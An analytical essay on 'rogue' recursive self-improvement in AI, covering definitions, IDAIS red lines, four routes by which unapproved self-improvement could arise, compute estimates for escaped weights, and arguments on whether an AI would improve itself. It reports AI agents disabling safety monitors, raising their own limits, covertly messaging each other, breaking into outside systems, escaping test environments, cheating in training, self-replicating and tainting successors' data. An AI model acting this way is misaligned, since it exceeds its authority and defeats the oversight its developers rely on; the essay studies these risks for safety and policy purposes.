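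"Rogue" can simply mean unauthorised, with no judgement of character. Computer security has used the word this way for years. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* uses a definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which describes a rogue device as "an unauthorized node on a network". A wireless router that someone plugged in without permission would fit that definition. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote in the same sense of a "rogue instance" of the agent program OpenClaw, which an attack had installed on thousands of systems without their owners' consent. Venkatesh Rao describes commentators on the July incident as pulled between seeing an early machine civilisation and seeing an ordinary security failure. Both camps could call the agents rogue in the sense of unauthorised.

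Describing an agent in human terms does not excuse its developer. In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke argues that if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people would blame OpenAI without first having to prove that the interns had no minds. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait, but admits that some of what the agents did is hard to describe in other words.

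Declining to call an AI system rogue can also mislead. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, was wary of calling OpenAI's models rogue because they had no agenda of their own and were trying to score well on a test. In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom accepts these facts but rejects the comfort people may take from them. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips ruins the world by making them very competently. It never replaces the goal people gave it, so it wouldn't be rogue by Buckley's standard either.

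The complaint is right about many headlines, but it applies much less to the definition used here, because all four questions are about what particular people did or can do. "Unsanctioned", the word the UK's AI Security Institute chose for an incident during its own tests, would be more neutral, but it would not cover a loop that a company approved and then lost control of.

### What rogue RSI is not

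Most automated AI research is sanctioned. When Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" a piece of work, it means that Claude does most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the supervisor to understand the output, so a company could report high levels of human approval while the quality of that approval fell. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses possible routes to catastrophe, recommends that any account of autonomous RSI specify how much humans are involved and where, because picking the research goal is very different from inspecting the finished weights.

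Ordinary software faults often do things nobody approved and are sometimes hard to stop, but they rarely improve anything. A bug that launches the same training job 500 times wastes a lot of money and leaves the company with 500 similar models. But a fault can cause rogue RSI. Suppose a company approves five rounds of an automated self-improvement loop, and an error in the scheduling software lets it run for 50. Nobody approved the last 45 rounds, so the loop is rogue even if the system isn't misaligned.

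An employee who uses company chips to mine cryptocurrency or train a private model is misusing compute. If the employee runs a self-improving loop on those chips, the loop is rogue, because the employee has no authority to approve it. METR's phrase "without human knowledge or permission" would exclude this case if the employee counts as the human. The World Economic Forum (2025) separates harmful uses of AI by people from harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems, and rogue RSI could begin with either.

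Self-replication copies a system without improving it. BGR reported that in trials at Fudan University, two older models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, made working copies of themselves 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. The researchers had asked them to do so. Replication still matters to RSI because a thousand copies can do more research than one, and copies in different places are harder to shut down.

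Control can also fail without self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorised channels and got into other organisations' systems, but they didn't train a successor. If an agent does the same to get chips for its own training, the incident may be the start of rogue RSI, depending on what the agent does with the chips.

### Hard cases

An agent might treat a routine instruction as permission to change its own restrictions. For example, an engineer tells it to fix whatever is holding up a training run, and it raises its own spending limit and turns off a monitor. The engineer approved the task but didn't approve or know about those changes, so both approval and understanding are missing. With the monitor off, observation may be missing too. An engineer who found out could probably still restore the old settings.

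OpenAI disclosed something close to this in October. An agent told not to send chat messages had switched off security alerts, and OpenAI hadn't determined whether this was overzealous obedience or evasion, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The answer matters a great deal for predicting what the agent will do next, but not for deciding whether anyone had authorised the change.

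An agent has to take most steps without explicit permission, because people rarely spell out everything they permit and an agent that asked about every step would be useless. Removing limits on the agent is different. If an instruction to do a job included permission to remove the limits on how to do it, the limits would have no purpose. Cases with conflicting instructions are harder to judge. Zvi Mowshowitz describes an OpenAI model that did approved research on training, found an improvement, and published it on GitHub because the project's rules said to, although its operators had told it to post only on Slack. Both instructions came from people, but the model also had to get around a restriction on outside access to publish, and neither instruction covered that.

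It is also debatable whether changing a restriction counts as self-improvement. A higher spending limit gives an agent more power without making it more capable. The change becomes part of rogue RSI if the agent uses its new freedom to build a better version of itself, which then improves itself further.

Suppose a company's executives approve a fully automated loop, and after a few rounds no employee can follow it. The logs may be complete, and the staff may still be able to cut the power. But Bodkin and colleagues write that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless", and on that view the loop becomes rogue once the staff lose track of it. Bodkin and colleagues ask only that somebody responsible understands each important part, so executives can still approve things they don't understand themselves, as they often do. A chief executive can sign off on a new drug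 without checking the chemistry because the company's chemists have checked it. In the automated loop, the only ones able to explain the work might be other AI systems.

The executives could also answer that they expected to lose track of the research and approved the loop anyway. This reply is more serious, because they understood the risk even if they didn't understand the research. Patients can validly consent to an experimental treatment whose effects nobody can predict. However, a patient accepts the risk for one person, and the executives would be accepting it for many people who had no say. If they don't have the authority to do that, the loop is rogue because it lacks valid approval, however well they understood the risk. People who think a company's board may take such risks will reach the opposite verdict, and the four questions can't settle who is right.

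This case may not be far off. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which agents start most other agents and "you steer by intent and monitor by exception", and he put Anthropic one stage below it. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Conitzer worries that people in this position will keep approving steps because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after seeing that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges defer to a fairly simple program on a question they know well, engineers are unlikely to overrule a superhuman one on a question that is new to them.

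When a hobbyist runs a loop on a downloaded model, it is unclear who the responsible people are. Conitzer tried a small version of this with a commercial AI system, asking it in one prompt to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so without further help and, when asked for improvements, tested a variety of them, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far weaker than the one that built it, so this wasn't RSI. But suppose a hobbyist with better equipment got a real loop going at home. The hobbyist approved it, may understand it reasonably well, can watch it and can switch off the computer. If the hobbyist is the person responsible, all four answers are yes and the loop is sanctioned.

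Unless the law requires permits for such loops, it seems better to accept that a hobbyist's self-improvement loop can be reckless without being rogue. Some would find this absurd, because the original developer never approved the loop and doesn't know about it, and neither the developer nor the government could stop it. But the developer arguably gave up its say by releasing the weights under a permissive licence. A government could claim a say by requiring permits, and an unlicensed loop would then be rogue however carefully its owner watched it. The loop would also become rogue if the system copied itself to other people's computers, because the hobbyist could no longer stop it.

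In the last case, a model subtly shapes a successor whose training people approved. For example, a model that generates training data might pass on a preference through its choice of examples. People approved the training run and the use of synthetic data, but nobody approved the preference or knew about it. Engineers could stop the run but would have no reason to. If they found out later, they would have to retrain the model, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that such flaws may not be detectable at all. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* covers work in which harmful traits pass to later versions after the attacker who introduced them has gone, and concludes that a safe-looking evaluation can't certify that a self-improving system is safe.

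This case is hard to classify because models that generate training data are used to shape their successors. Engineers who know that unintended traits sometimes pass between models have in some sense accepted that risk, but they haven't accepted every possible trait, just as hiring a builder doesn't mean accepting every possible defect. Some would distinguish an accidental quirk from a model selecting data to preserve its own aims. The second is much more alarming, but people approved neither. Perhaps it is fairest to say that people sanctioned the loop but not this change within it. If the change made later models better at avoiding oversight, the whole loop could become rogue without anyone noticing when it happened.

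### "Explicit human approval and assistance"

The best-known wording of such a rule comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), at which scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system "should be able to" copy or improve itself unless it has "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule applies to exact copies and to new systems "of similar or greater abilities", so it covers a successor with entirely different weights. On the second day, the scientists discussed their proposal with senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by the nonprofit FAR.AI.

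"Explicit" rules out silence, and it ought to rule out permission that an agent infers from a routine instruction. It probably also rules out relying on a general research budget. A proper approval would name the model, what it may change, how much compute it may use and how many rounds it may run. But a poor approval can also be explicit, such as "We approve all future improvements." This is why Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies can meaningfully follow the statement only if people continue to understand the work. Adding detail also has a drawback. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion.

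The rule on copying is strict if read literally, because agents routinely start further instances of the same model to split up a job, and each instance is a copy. The signatories are unlikely to have wanted separate approval for each copy. A sensible reading would allow a standing approval that limits how many copies an agent may start and where.

"Assistance" is the strangest word in the sentence, and it changes the rule more than any other because it requires people to help as well as approve. If supplying chips and electricity counts as help, almost any loop would qualify and the word adds nothing. If people have to do some of the work themselves, a fully automated loop breaks the rule even when everyone with authority has approved it. A company might try to comply by having the loop halt after each generation until an employee releases the chips for the next, but it is hard to see how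 that differs from a second approval. Requiring people to design the tests for each generation would be real assistance. It would also keep somebody familiar with the work, though it would slow the work down.

The signatories' phrase "should be able to" also refers to what a system can do, rather than what it does. Under a literal reading, a developer breaks the rule by having a model that could improve itself without permission, even if it never has. The Fudan experiment doesn't quite show such a model, since the researchers gave the instruction and set up the system. The signatories would require developers to show convincingly that their systems won't break the rule. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from a later meeting in Venice, adds that developers should show this to their national authorities.

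Another of the Beijing red lines is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other lines. This helps with the case of a model that shapes its successor, because people who approve a training run based on a misleading evaluation haven't understood what they are approving.

A campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, whose French title is *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives a looser version as an example of a possible red line. It would prohibit systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without "explicit human authorization". Adding "significantly" sensibly exempts small improvements, although many of them can add up to a large one. Omitting "assistance" means a company could authorise a loop in which people do none of the work. The campaign separately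 lists a ban on systems that people can't immediately terminate if they lose meaningful control. Under both rules, a board could approve a fully automated loop that nobody understood, as long as someone could still turn it off.

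## How it could happen inside and outside a developer

Rogue RSI could begin in at least four ways. AI agents inside a company could start a training run that nobody approved. A model could give an approved successor traits that nobody approved. People could hand AI systems one decision after another until human approval was a formality. Or a model's weights could leave the company, and self-improvement could continue somewhere else.

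In each case, a loop requires every one of several steps to succeed. A more capable model makes most of the steps more likely at once, so they aren't independent, and their probabilities can't simply be multiplied, which would give about 3% for five steps at 50% each. It is more useful to find the hardest step in each case and see whether it is getting easier.

Several researchers and companies have listed such routes. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, set out the main risks after a two-day workshop with 20 experts. Anthropic has listed eight pathways from misaligned AI to catastrophe, which the LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises. Four of them could lead to rogue RSI fairly directly: hidden code flaws that help a future model, tampering with future models' training data, escape from the company,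 and a lasting unapproved deployment inside the company. The eight do not include people simply approving too much, which is the route on which most of the early steps have already happened.

### An unapproved training run on company chips

For agents to run a loop on their own company's chips, six things have to be true:

1. They can use enough chips, along with the code and data for training.
2. They have some reason to start a run that nobody asked for.
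3. No person or monitor blocks it.
4. Nobody notices it before it finishes.
5. It produces a more capable model.
6. The new model gets to run too, with enough access to repeat the process.

Agents already have access to some chips, code and data wherever a company lets them run experiments. They might also have a reason to seek more compute. The podcaster Rob Wiblin points out that companies train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved a problem, and extra compute helps with most problems.

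In February and March 2026, METR examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to set up a rogue deployment. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. A rogue deployment doesn't have to train anything, so this finding covers only the early part of the path to rogue self-improvement. METR also let companies leave the exercise without public notice, so a company could have dropped out to hide a problem.

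According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were supposed to work separately but began leaving each other messages on a message board on 12 May. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know about the message board or what it meant. A monitor raised the alarm on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. By then the agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers inside OpenAI. They had also pooled the compute of test runs that were meant to be separate.

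These agents took control of computers that nobody had given them, as an unapproved training run might require, but they didn't train a successor. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs. In September it paused training again because agents had escaped from another isolated test environment, despite security upgrades since July (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company could still stop its own runs on both occasions.

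The step most likely to fail is keeping a useful training run secret. Chips are scarce and research teams compete for them, so if thousands were unavailable for weeks, somebody would probably investigate. A run small enough to escape notice would most likely produce a slightly modified model, not one that is better at AI research. This protection would weaken if training needed far fewer chips, or if agents managed the chips, because investigators would then rely on those agents for information. Clymer and colleagues worry about a more extreme case, in which agents have compromised the company's servers and the developers no longer know what code their machines are running.

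### An approved run with an unapproved result

A model that influences its successor doesn't have to take any compute, because the company pays for the training run. The process starts when the model produces data, code or tests for the successor that carry something the developers didn't intend. Reviewers then have to miss it, its effect has to survive the rest of training, and pre-deployment tests have to miss the effect too. Finally, the successor has to do the same kind of work and pass the trait on.

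A misaligned model might do this deliberately. Clymer and colleagues describe how a model could put dangerous goals into synthetic training data, falsify the results of a safety experiment, or fail to report harmful behaviour when a developer uses it to judge another model. Anthropic assessed tampering with future models' data and planting flaws in their code as separate pathways in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview.

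An approved run can also go wrong without any model planning it. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the July incident and found that elaborate cheating became more common as the run went on, with agents searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the cybersecurity tests. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased during the run. OpenAI believes this habit began in other training, where agents were supposed to work together, and spread to tasks where they weren't.

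People had approved that run, but they had not approved a model that cheats in elaborate ways. The tests didn't stop the model either. Daniel Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told US senators that the models involved had apparently gone through some alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit. The incident covers the first part of the chain but not the loop, because OpenAI does not describe an earlier model arranging any of this or a trait passing down several generations.

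Persistence is the least plausible part of this scenario. A model acting deliberately would have to predict how its small contribution would affect a network that nobody had trained yet. The effect would then have to survive further training, some of it intended to remove such traits. An accidental quirk requires no prediction, but usually nothing would make it persist, and it could fade as easily as grow.

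Cheating may be an exception. If the scoring rewards it, each new generation can learn it, even if nothing passes from one model to the next. A company that keeps using the same flawed scoring could therefore get the same unapproved trait in several generations of increasingly capable models. That makes the accidental version of this route more plausible than the deliberate one, at least with current models.

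### Approval that becomes a formality

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls and today's abilities spread through the economy. In the second, AI does most of the development work, while people still choose the direction and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the industry is probably heading here. In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace of progress then depends on compute, and people mostly oversee and verify the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI.

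Anthropic says it is least certain about how alignment would turn out in this last future. The models might solve problems that human researchers haven't, or be wise enough to halt development if they failed to. Or today's rare misalignments could compound from one generation to the next, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lost control of the models.

This can happen without any agent breaking a rule. The agents become so productive that human review is the slowest part of the work. The company cuts back on review, and its staff gradually lose the ability to judge what they are approving. Each generation of agents has small misalignments, some of which survive into the next and grow faster than the company corrects them. Eventually, people either notice the problem too late to stop the process or never realise that they should stop it.

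Anthropic has already reached the start of this chain, since human code review has become a bottleneck there. Clymer and colleagues expect competition to push companies into giving most of their software research to agents. They count most research and engineering as automated once losing the agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half the company's software engineers and researchers. A company past that point would find it very hard to go back.

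Kokotajlo says that people at AI companies now work like managers with AI employees, but that full automation would make them more like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs. They would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on, while the pace kept increasing. They might still have the power to intervene, as a board can dismiss a chief executive, but they would need information from a source independent of the AIs to know when they should.

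The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that control would be lost gradually. One of its seven warning signs is "model and behavior drift", in which a system slowly loses its alignment over repeated deployments. The report links this drift to recursive self-improvement. The institute says that all seven signs have already appeared in experiments, research or commercial use, but that there is not yet hard evidence that AI could cause a loss of control. The two claims are compatible because warning signs can appear without a loss of control following.

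Small misalignments compound if each generation of AI adds bad behaviour faster than safety work removes it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation would behave badly twice as often as the last if nobody intervened. If safety work removes 60% of the bad behaviour in each generation, the rate falls by a fifth per generation and is down by about nine-tenths after ten. If it removes only 40%, the rate rises by a fifth per generation and is about six times as high after ten. A moderate difference in the quality of safety work can therefore determine whether the problem shrinks or grows.

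The claim that misalignment will grow over generations is the weakest step in this argument. Nobody has published a measurement of such growth across several generations of leading models. The Hyperagents experiment showed only that an insecure habit persisted in a small system, not that it grew. Developers also compare each model with earlier ones and can correct problems they find.

Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they find. Kokotajlo gives three reasons to expect them to find less: models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting better at hacking, which could include covering up the evidence. A fall in observed misbehaviour could then mean either that the models had improved or that the tests had stopped working. Anthropic admits that it may not be possible to build tools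 to distinguish the two.

With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it was less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests, so the change does not reflect a measured increase in risk from one generation to the next. It kept its rating for the risk from automated AI research at low because the model was still much less capable than Anthropic's researchers and engineers.

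### Weights that leave the company

Outsiders or employees could steal a model's weights, or a model could copy its own weights to outside computers. People can also run self-improvement loops on weights that a developer has released for anyone to download, which involves no escape. An escaped model needs computers powerful enough to run it, which it has to pay for, steal or get with people's help. It also has to keep running when others try to shut it down. For recursive self-improvement, it must then use its resources to produce a more capable model, and the new model has to do the same.

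Clymer and colleagues compare escaped agents to ticking time bombs, which might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. How long this takes depends mostly on compute. Suppose progress is proportional to compute, much as in Anthropic's third future. A step that takes a company six months would then take a system five years with a tenth of the company's compute, 50 years with a hundredth, and 500 years with a thousandth.

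Even a hundredth of the chips used to pre-train a leading model would be hundreds or thousands of chips, and the escaped system would need them for decades. Compute is the hardest requirement for it to meet, and on this calculation the system would hardly improve before the rest of the world overtook it.

The calculation could be badly wrong, though. If about 90% of the compute goes to experiments, as in the estimate for OpenAI that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the 50 years would be 45 years of experiments and five years of training. A system that took the company's research notes and training code along with the weights could skip experiments the company had already done. If it could skip all 45 years of experiments, the step would take five years.

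That saving applies only to steps the company has already worked out. For the next step, the escaped system would have to run its own experiments, unless it could keep copying the company's results. Stolen know-how therefore helps a system catch up more than get ahead. The system could replace some experiments with more thinking, but that also requires chips.

An escaped system might also get more chips over time. If it started with a hundredth of the company's compute and doubled that every year, it would finish the step in about five years, even without stolen know-how. The table combines the two assumptions.

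| What the escaped system has | Time for a step that takes the company six months |
|---|---|
| A hundredth of the company's compute | 50 years |
| The same, and know-how that replaces all experiments | 5 years |
| A hundredth at first, doubling every year | about 5 years |
| Compute doubling every year, and the know-how | a little over 2 years |

Doubling its compute every year would be harder for the system than it looks, because after five years it would be using about a third as much as the company had at the start. Hiding that many chips from their owners is much harder than hiding a few, and the system would have to earn a great deal of money to buy them. The first hundredth of the company's compute is more affordable. If developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a hundredth of that is a few million, which a successful criminal group could afford.

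If a government stole the weights, the arithmetic might not apply, because the government could run them in its own data centres. Clymer and colleagues point out that thieves could use stolen software to build more powerful systems without first hiring talented researchers. An escape is therefore most dangerous when somebody with plenty of chips is waiting for the weights. The original company would not control the resulting self-improvement loop, even if the thieves supervised it closely.

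General progress in software helps an escaped system too. If software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then in a little over four years a given result will need only a hundredth of the compute it needs today. The escaped system would need access to the new methods, many of which companies keep secret. Leading companies would also have better models by then, but catching up with today's leading models might be enough to do serious harm.

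The cheapest way for an AI system to improve itself is to fine-tune its existing weights instead of training a new model from scratch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports rapid progress on PostTrainBench, which tests how much an AI agent can improve an open-weight model. The best score was 9.9% in September 2025 and 23.2% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By August, a system called Locus, built on Claude Opus 5 by the company Intology, had reached 44.7%. With more compute, the models Locus trained collectively beat the official human-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B.

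Qwen3-1.7B is a small model, far weaker than Locus, the agent improving it. Locus has shown that it can do a skilled trainer's work, but not that it can make a better version of itself. An escaped system could probably use the same skills to get better at particular tasks, including earning money or finding computers. It is much less clear how much fine-tuning could raise its general ability before it needed another large training run.

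Clymer and colleagues set the threshold at which escape becomes especially dangerous as the point where agents can quickly improve to catastrophic abilities, for example within a year, "with little compute" and help from no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills. They define little compute as "less than 100x" what leading developers use for training. Read literally, that could be far more than any leading developer uses, so they may have meant less than a hundredth. They say AI may never cross the threshold if there are no rapid software improvements that need little compute. On a hundredth of the compute, the simple calculation gives only a fiftieth of a six-month step in the first year.

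### Copying is easier than improving

Researchers have studied escape and copying in more detail than what would happen afterwards. In 2024, METR published an analysis of rogue replication, or how AI systems might spread beyond human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, says a system would have to earn money, acquire computers, install and maintain copies of itself, and adapt when circumstances or security measures change. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

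Models have since become able to do many of these things. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites tests from 2025 in which models could rent cloud computers, write code that spreads itself, and copy out their own weights when security was simple. These were separate tasks, however, and a system that can do each one may still fail to combine them.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process of self-replication. The AI system had to work out its own plan, transfer its code and weights to another device, and produce a copy with the same functions as the original. The last requirement matters because installing some other model is much easier than reproducing the complete system. But the target device was part of an experiment, so the test doesn't show whether the system could get past a company's defences.

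*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) added a more hostile setting, in which an automated process periodically reclaims resources by shutting down some of the services that agents have deployed. An escaped system would face something like this if cloud companies were looking for it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (May 2026) studied agents that both break into computers and copy themselves. It concluded that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy agents that spread by themselves.

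The May paper is more cautious about agents spreading on their own initiative. Leading agents have already tried to copy themselves out in controlled tests, but current systems may not have a lasting motivation to replicate. A leading model that went rogue would also have to take its weights with it or recreate them, and might need specialised equipment and much more hardware to run. Most computers it could break into would be useless for running it.

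*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a replicating system that resists shutdown while "continuously improving its capabilities". None of these tests measured whether a system could improve itself in this way. Training a large model requires many suitable chips that exchange data quickly, so ten thousand ordinary computers scattered across the internet are a poor substitute for a data centre.

In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario on the Alignment Forum, rogue AIs also lack the compute to improve themselves beyond fine-tuning and better scaffolding, and they stay well behind the models inside AI companies. The scenario branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo's organisation and others. The rogue AIs appear in mid-2026, after a company releases the weights of a capable model, and there are about 100,000 copies by November. About 70% of them are trying to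 earn money, often for the people who first deployed them, and 3% have destructive aims.

The story changes in October 2027, when a much more capable model called Agent-4 realises its developer is about to replace it with a safer one. It escapes, copies itself widely and starts work on its successor. The United States and China respond by cooperating on a safer superintelligence and introducing secure hardware to cut off the rogue systems' compute.

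The scenario explores how events might fit together. Its figures are not measurements, though the author offers separate forecasts to support them. Its mid-2026 starting point has passed, and no self-sustaining population of rogue AIs is publicly known. The idea that a later escape would be more dangerous is still sound. A model that escapes after it can do leading research needs only chips to continue, while one that escapes before then won't manage that research with fewer chips than it had inside the company.

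### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved run inside the company | Slow, unless agents get a large share of the chips | Chip use should reveal a large run, but a small one could pass unnoticed | Good if staff find it early and the weights haven't left |
| Approved run with an unapproved result | The company's normal pace | Everyone knows about the run, but perhaps nobody knows about the flaw | Requires retraining from a clean version |
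| Approval as a formality | The company's pace, which may be accelerating | The delegation is visible, but the growing misalignment may not be | Possible in principle, but costly once the company depends on its agents |
| Weights outside the company | Escape may be quick, but improvement is probably slow | A theft can stay secret, though large-scale use of chips is harder to hide | Very poor, because nobody can recall every copy |

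The routes that use approved runs would be faster. Agents that secretly took 1% of a company's chips would face the same 50-year step as an escaped system with a hundredth of the compute. Access to the company's newest code and models would help them a good deal. But a model that influenced an approved successor would benefit from the company's whole training budget and from its developers' efforts to make that successor more capable.

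A company can normally see its own large training runs, but outsiders often can't. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos, and that whoever keeps going while others pause has a lot to gain. Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that there had been several rogue "swarms" of agents at OpenAI, at least one of which seriously compromised its internal infrastructure. He said METR could investigate only one incident and had just six days on the premises. If similar agents started a training run, the public would have to rely on the company to find and disclose it.

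Kokotajlo focuses mostly on automated research inside companies, because they have the strongest models and the chips, and are where successors are developed. He estimates a roughly 50% chance that companies will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, and he expects an automated research operation to have hundreds of times as many. He fears that if far more capable agents pursued their own aims in a year or two, people might not notice until it was too late.

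Kokotajlo also told the senators that, according to recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on AI research and development, and he suggested a figure such as 10% instead. If progress were proportional to research compute, that cut would mean that progress that now takes six months would take two and a half years. Kokotajlo is not a neutral observer, since he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, but his reasons for focusing on what happens inside companies don't depend on anyone's opinion of OpenAI.

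Others are less sure how much automation would change. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the case for preparing to slow AI development. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated research, but much less understanding of how far this would accelerate AI or what risks it would bring. It still recommended some preparation. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* devotes far more attention to systems outside companies than Kokotajlo did in his testimony, but the model that threatens everyone in it was also built by a leading company, on the company's own chips, before escaping.

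## Whether an AI would improve itself without permission

Rogue RSI can happen regardless of what an AI system is trying to do, if people approve too much or a software error keeps a loop running. But an agent that starts its own training run, or copies its weights out of the company to continue improving elsewhere, needs a reason to do so. The oldest explanation is that almost any goal would provide one, since a more capable system has a better chance of reaching its goal. A later argument is that a capable AI would avoid improving itself, for the same reasons that people worry about building one. In this debate, "want" and "fear" are shorthand for how a system's actions fit together and imply nothing about feelings.

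### The classical argument

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently advanced system would try to improve itself whatever goal its designers had given it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom included this in a broader thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, illustrated the idea on the podcast *Lawfare Daily* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024) with money, which helps whether someone wants to produce paperclips, wheat or documentaries. Being smarter also helps with all of these goals.

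For self-improvement, the argument needs four premises:

1. A system with a goal will achieve more of it if the system becomes more capable.
2. The system can work this out.
3. It can act on the conclusion.
4. Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

More capability usually helps, but getting it takes time and chips that the system could use on the goal itself. Suppose an agent can double its speed by spending 100 hours on improving itself. If it has 50 hours of work left, improving itself first would make the job take 125 hours. It saves time only if more than 200 hours of work remain. An agent that fixes a bug and then stops would therefore gain nothing, while one with an open-ended research goal might. Bostrom also allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that needs less intelligence of its own because it can rely on good advice from others. But if an agent can't do the task at all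 at its present level, it has no quicker alternative to improving itself.

An AI system might not work out for itself that self-improvement would serve its goals. Omohundro reasoned about an ideal agent that follows its goals through to all their consequences, and training doesn't guarantee that a network will do this. Current models can recite the case for self-improvement when asked, but they might never use it while doing a job.

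For now, an AI that concluded it should improve itself would have the most difficulty acting on that conclusion. It would need chips, access and research skill, and would have to evade the monitors. With a hundredth of a company's compute, it could take decades to complete a step that takes the company months. These obstacles shrink as models improve and companies give them more access.

Whether a system would improve itself without permission also depends on what else it values. Money is useful for nearly everything, yet most people don't rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they think it's wrong. Developers try to train models to stay within the authority they've been given, and a model that reliably did so would not improve itself without permission even if it saw the advantage. The classical argument doesn't rule out such a model. Bostrom's orthogonality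 thesis is only that capability and goals can vary independently, so making a system smarter doesn't necessarily make its goals better. No general argument can settle whether training has worked for a particular model.

### Salib's argument that a prudent AI would hold back

Omohundro and Bostrom also expected an advanced system to protect its present goals, because it would stop working towards them if they changed. This complicates the classical argument that such a system would improve itself, since the improved version might not keep those goals. Salib developed this objection most fully in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

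People worry about advanced AI because it is hard to give a system the intended goal, greater capability doesn't correct a wrong goal, and a system with a wrong goal has reasons to gather resources and resist interference. Salib points out that these problems arise whoever builds the system, including another AI. In his version of the paperclip story, an AI that makes paperclips builds a stronger AI to collect steel. The stronger AI starts taking apart the hardware the first one runs on, and wins the fight that follows.

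An AI might seem to have an easier alignment problem than people do, since it only has to align its successor with itself. The simplest method would be to give the successor a copy of its own goal, but if each system gets credit only for the paperclips it makes, the two are competitors. The first AI could instead tie both systems to a single score, stored in one place, so that neither could do well without the other.

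Salib thinks this fails as well, because a trained system may not care about its official score. It may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with the score during training. In one experiment Salib describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a simple video game, where each chest took one key. There were never more keys than chests in training, so the AI learned to collect every key first. In a game with plenty of spare keys, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. An AI with such an aim would have to find the aim in its own weights before it could pass it on, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

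Whether an AI refrains from improving itself without permission depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: seeing the danger, improving AI, and aligning a more capable AI with itself.

| Order in which the abilities appear | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| See, improve, align | Holds back until it can align a successor |
| See, align, improve | Starts once it can do all three |
| Improve, see, align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align a successor |
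| Improve, align, see | Improves without a pause |
| Align before either of the others | Improves as soon as it is able to |

Salib considers the order in the top row by far the most likely, because harder abilities should come later. Most people can follow the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, very few can improve a leading model, and nobody knows how to align one reliably. The earlier abilities are also largely prerequisites for the later ones. To improve itself deliberately, an AI has to understand that it is a system with goals and that a better system would pursue those goals more effectively, which is most of what it needs to understand the danger. Building an AI that is both capable and aligned, in turn, requires the ability to build a capable one.

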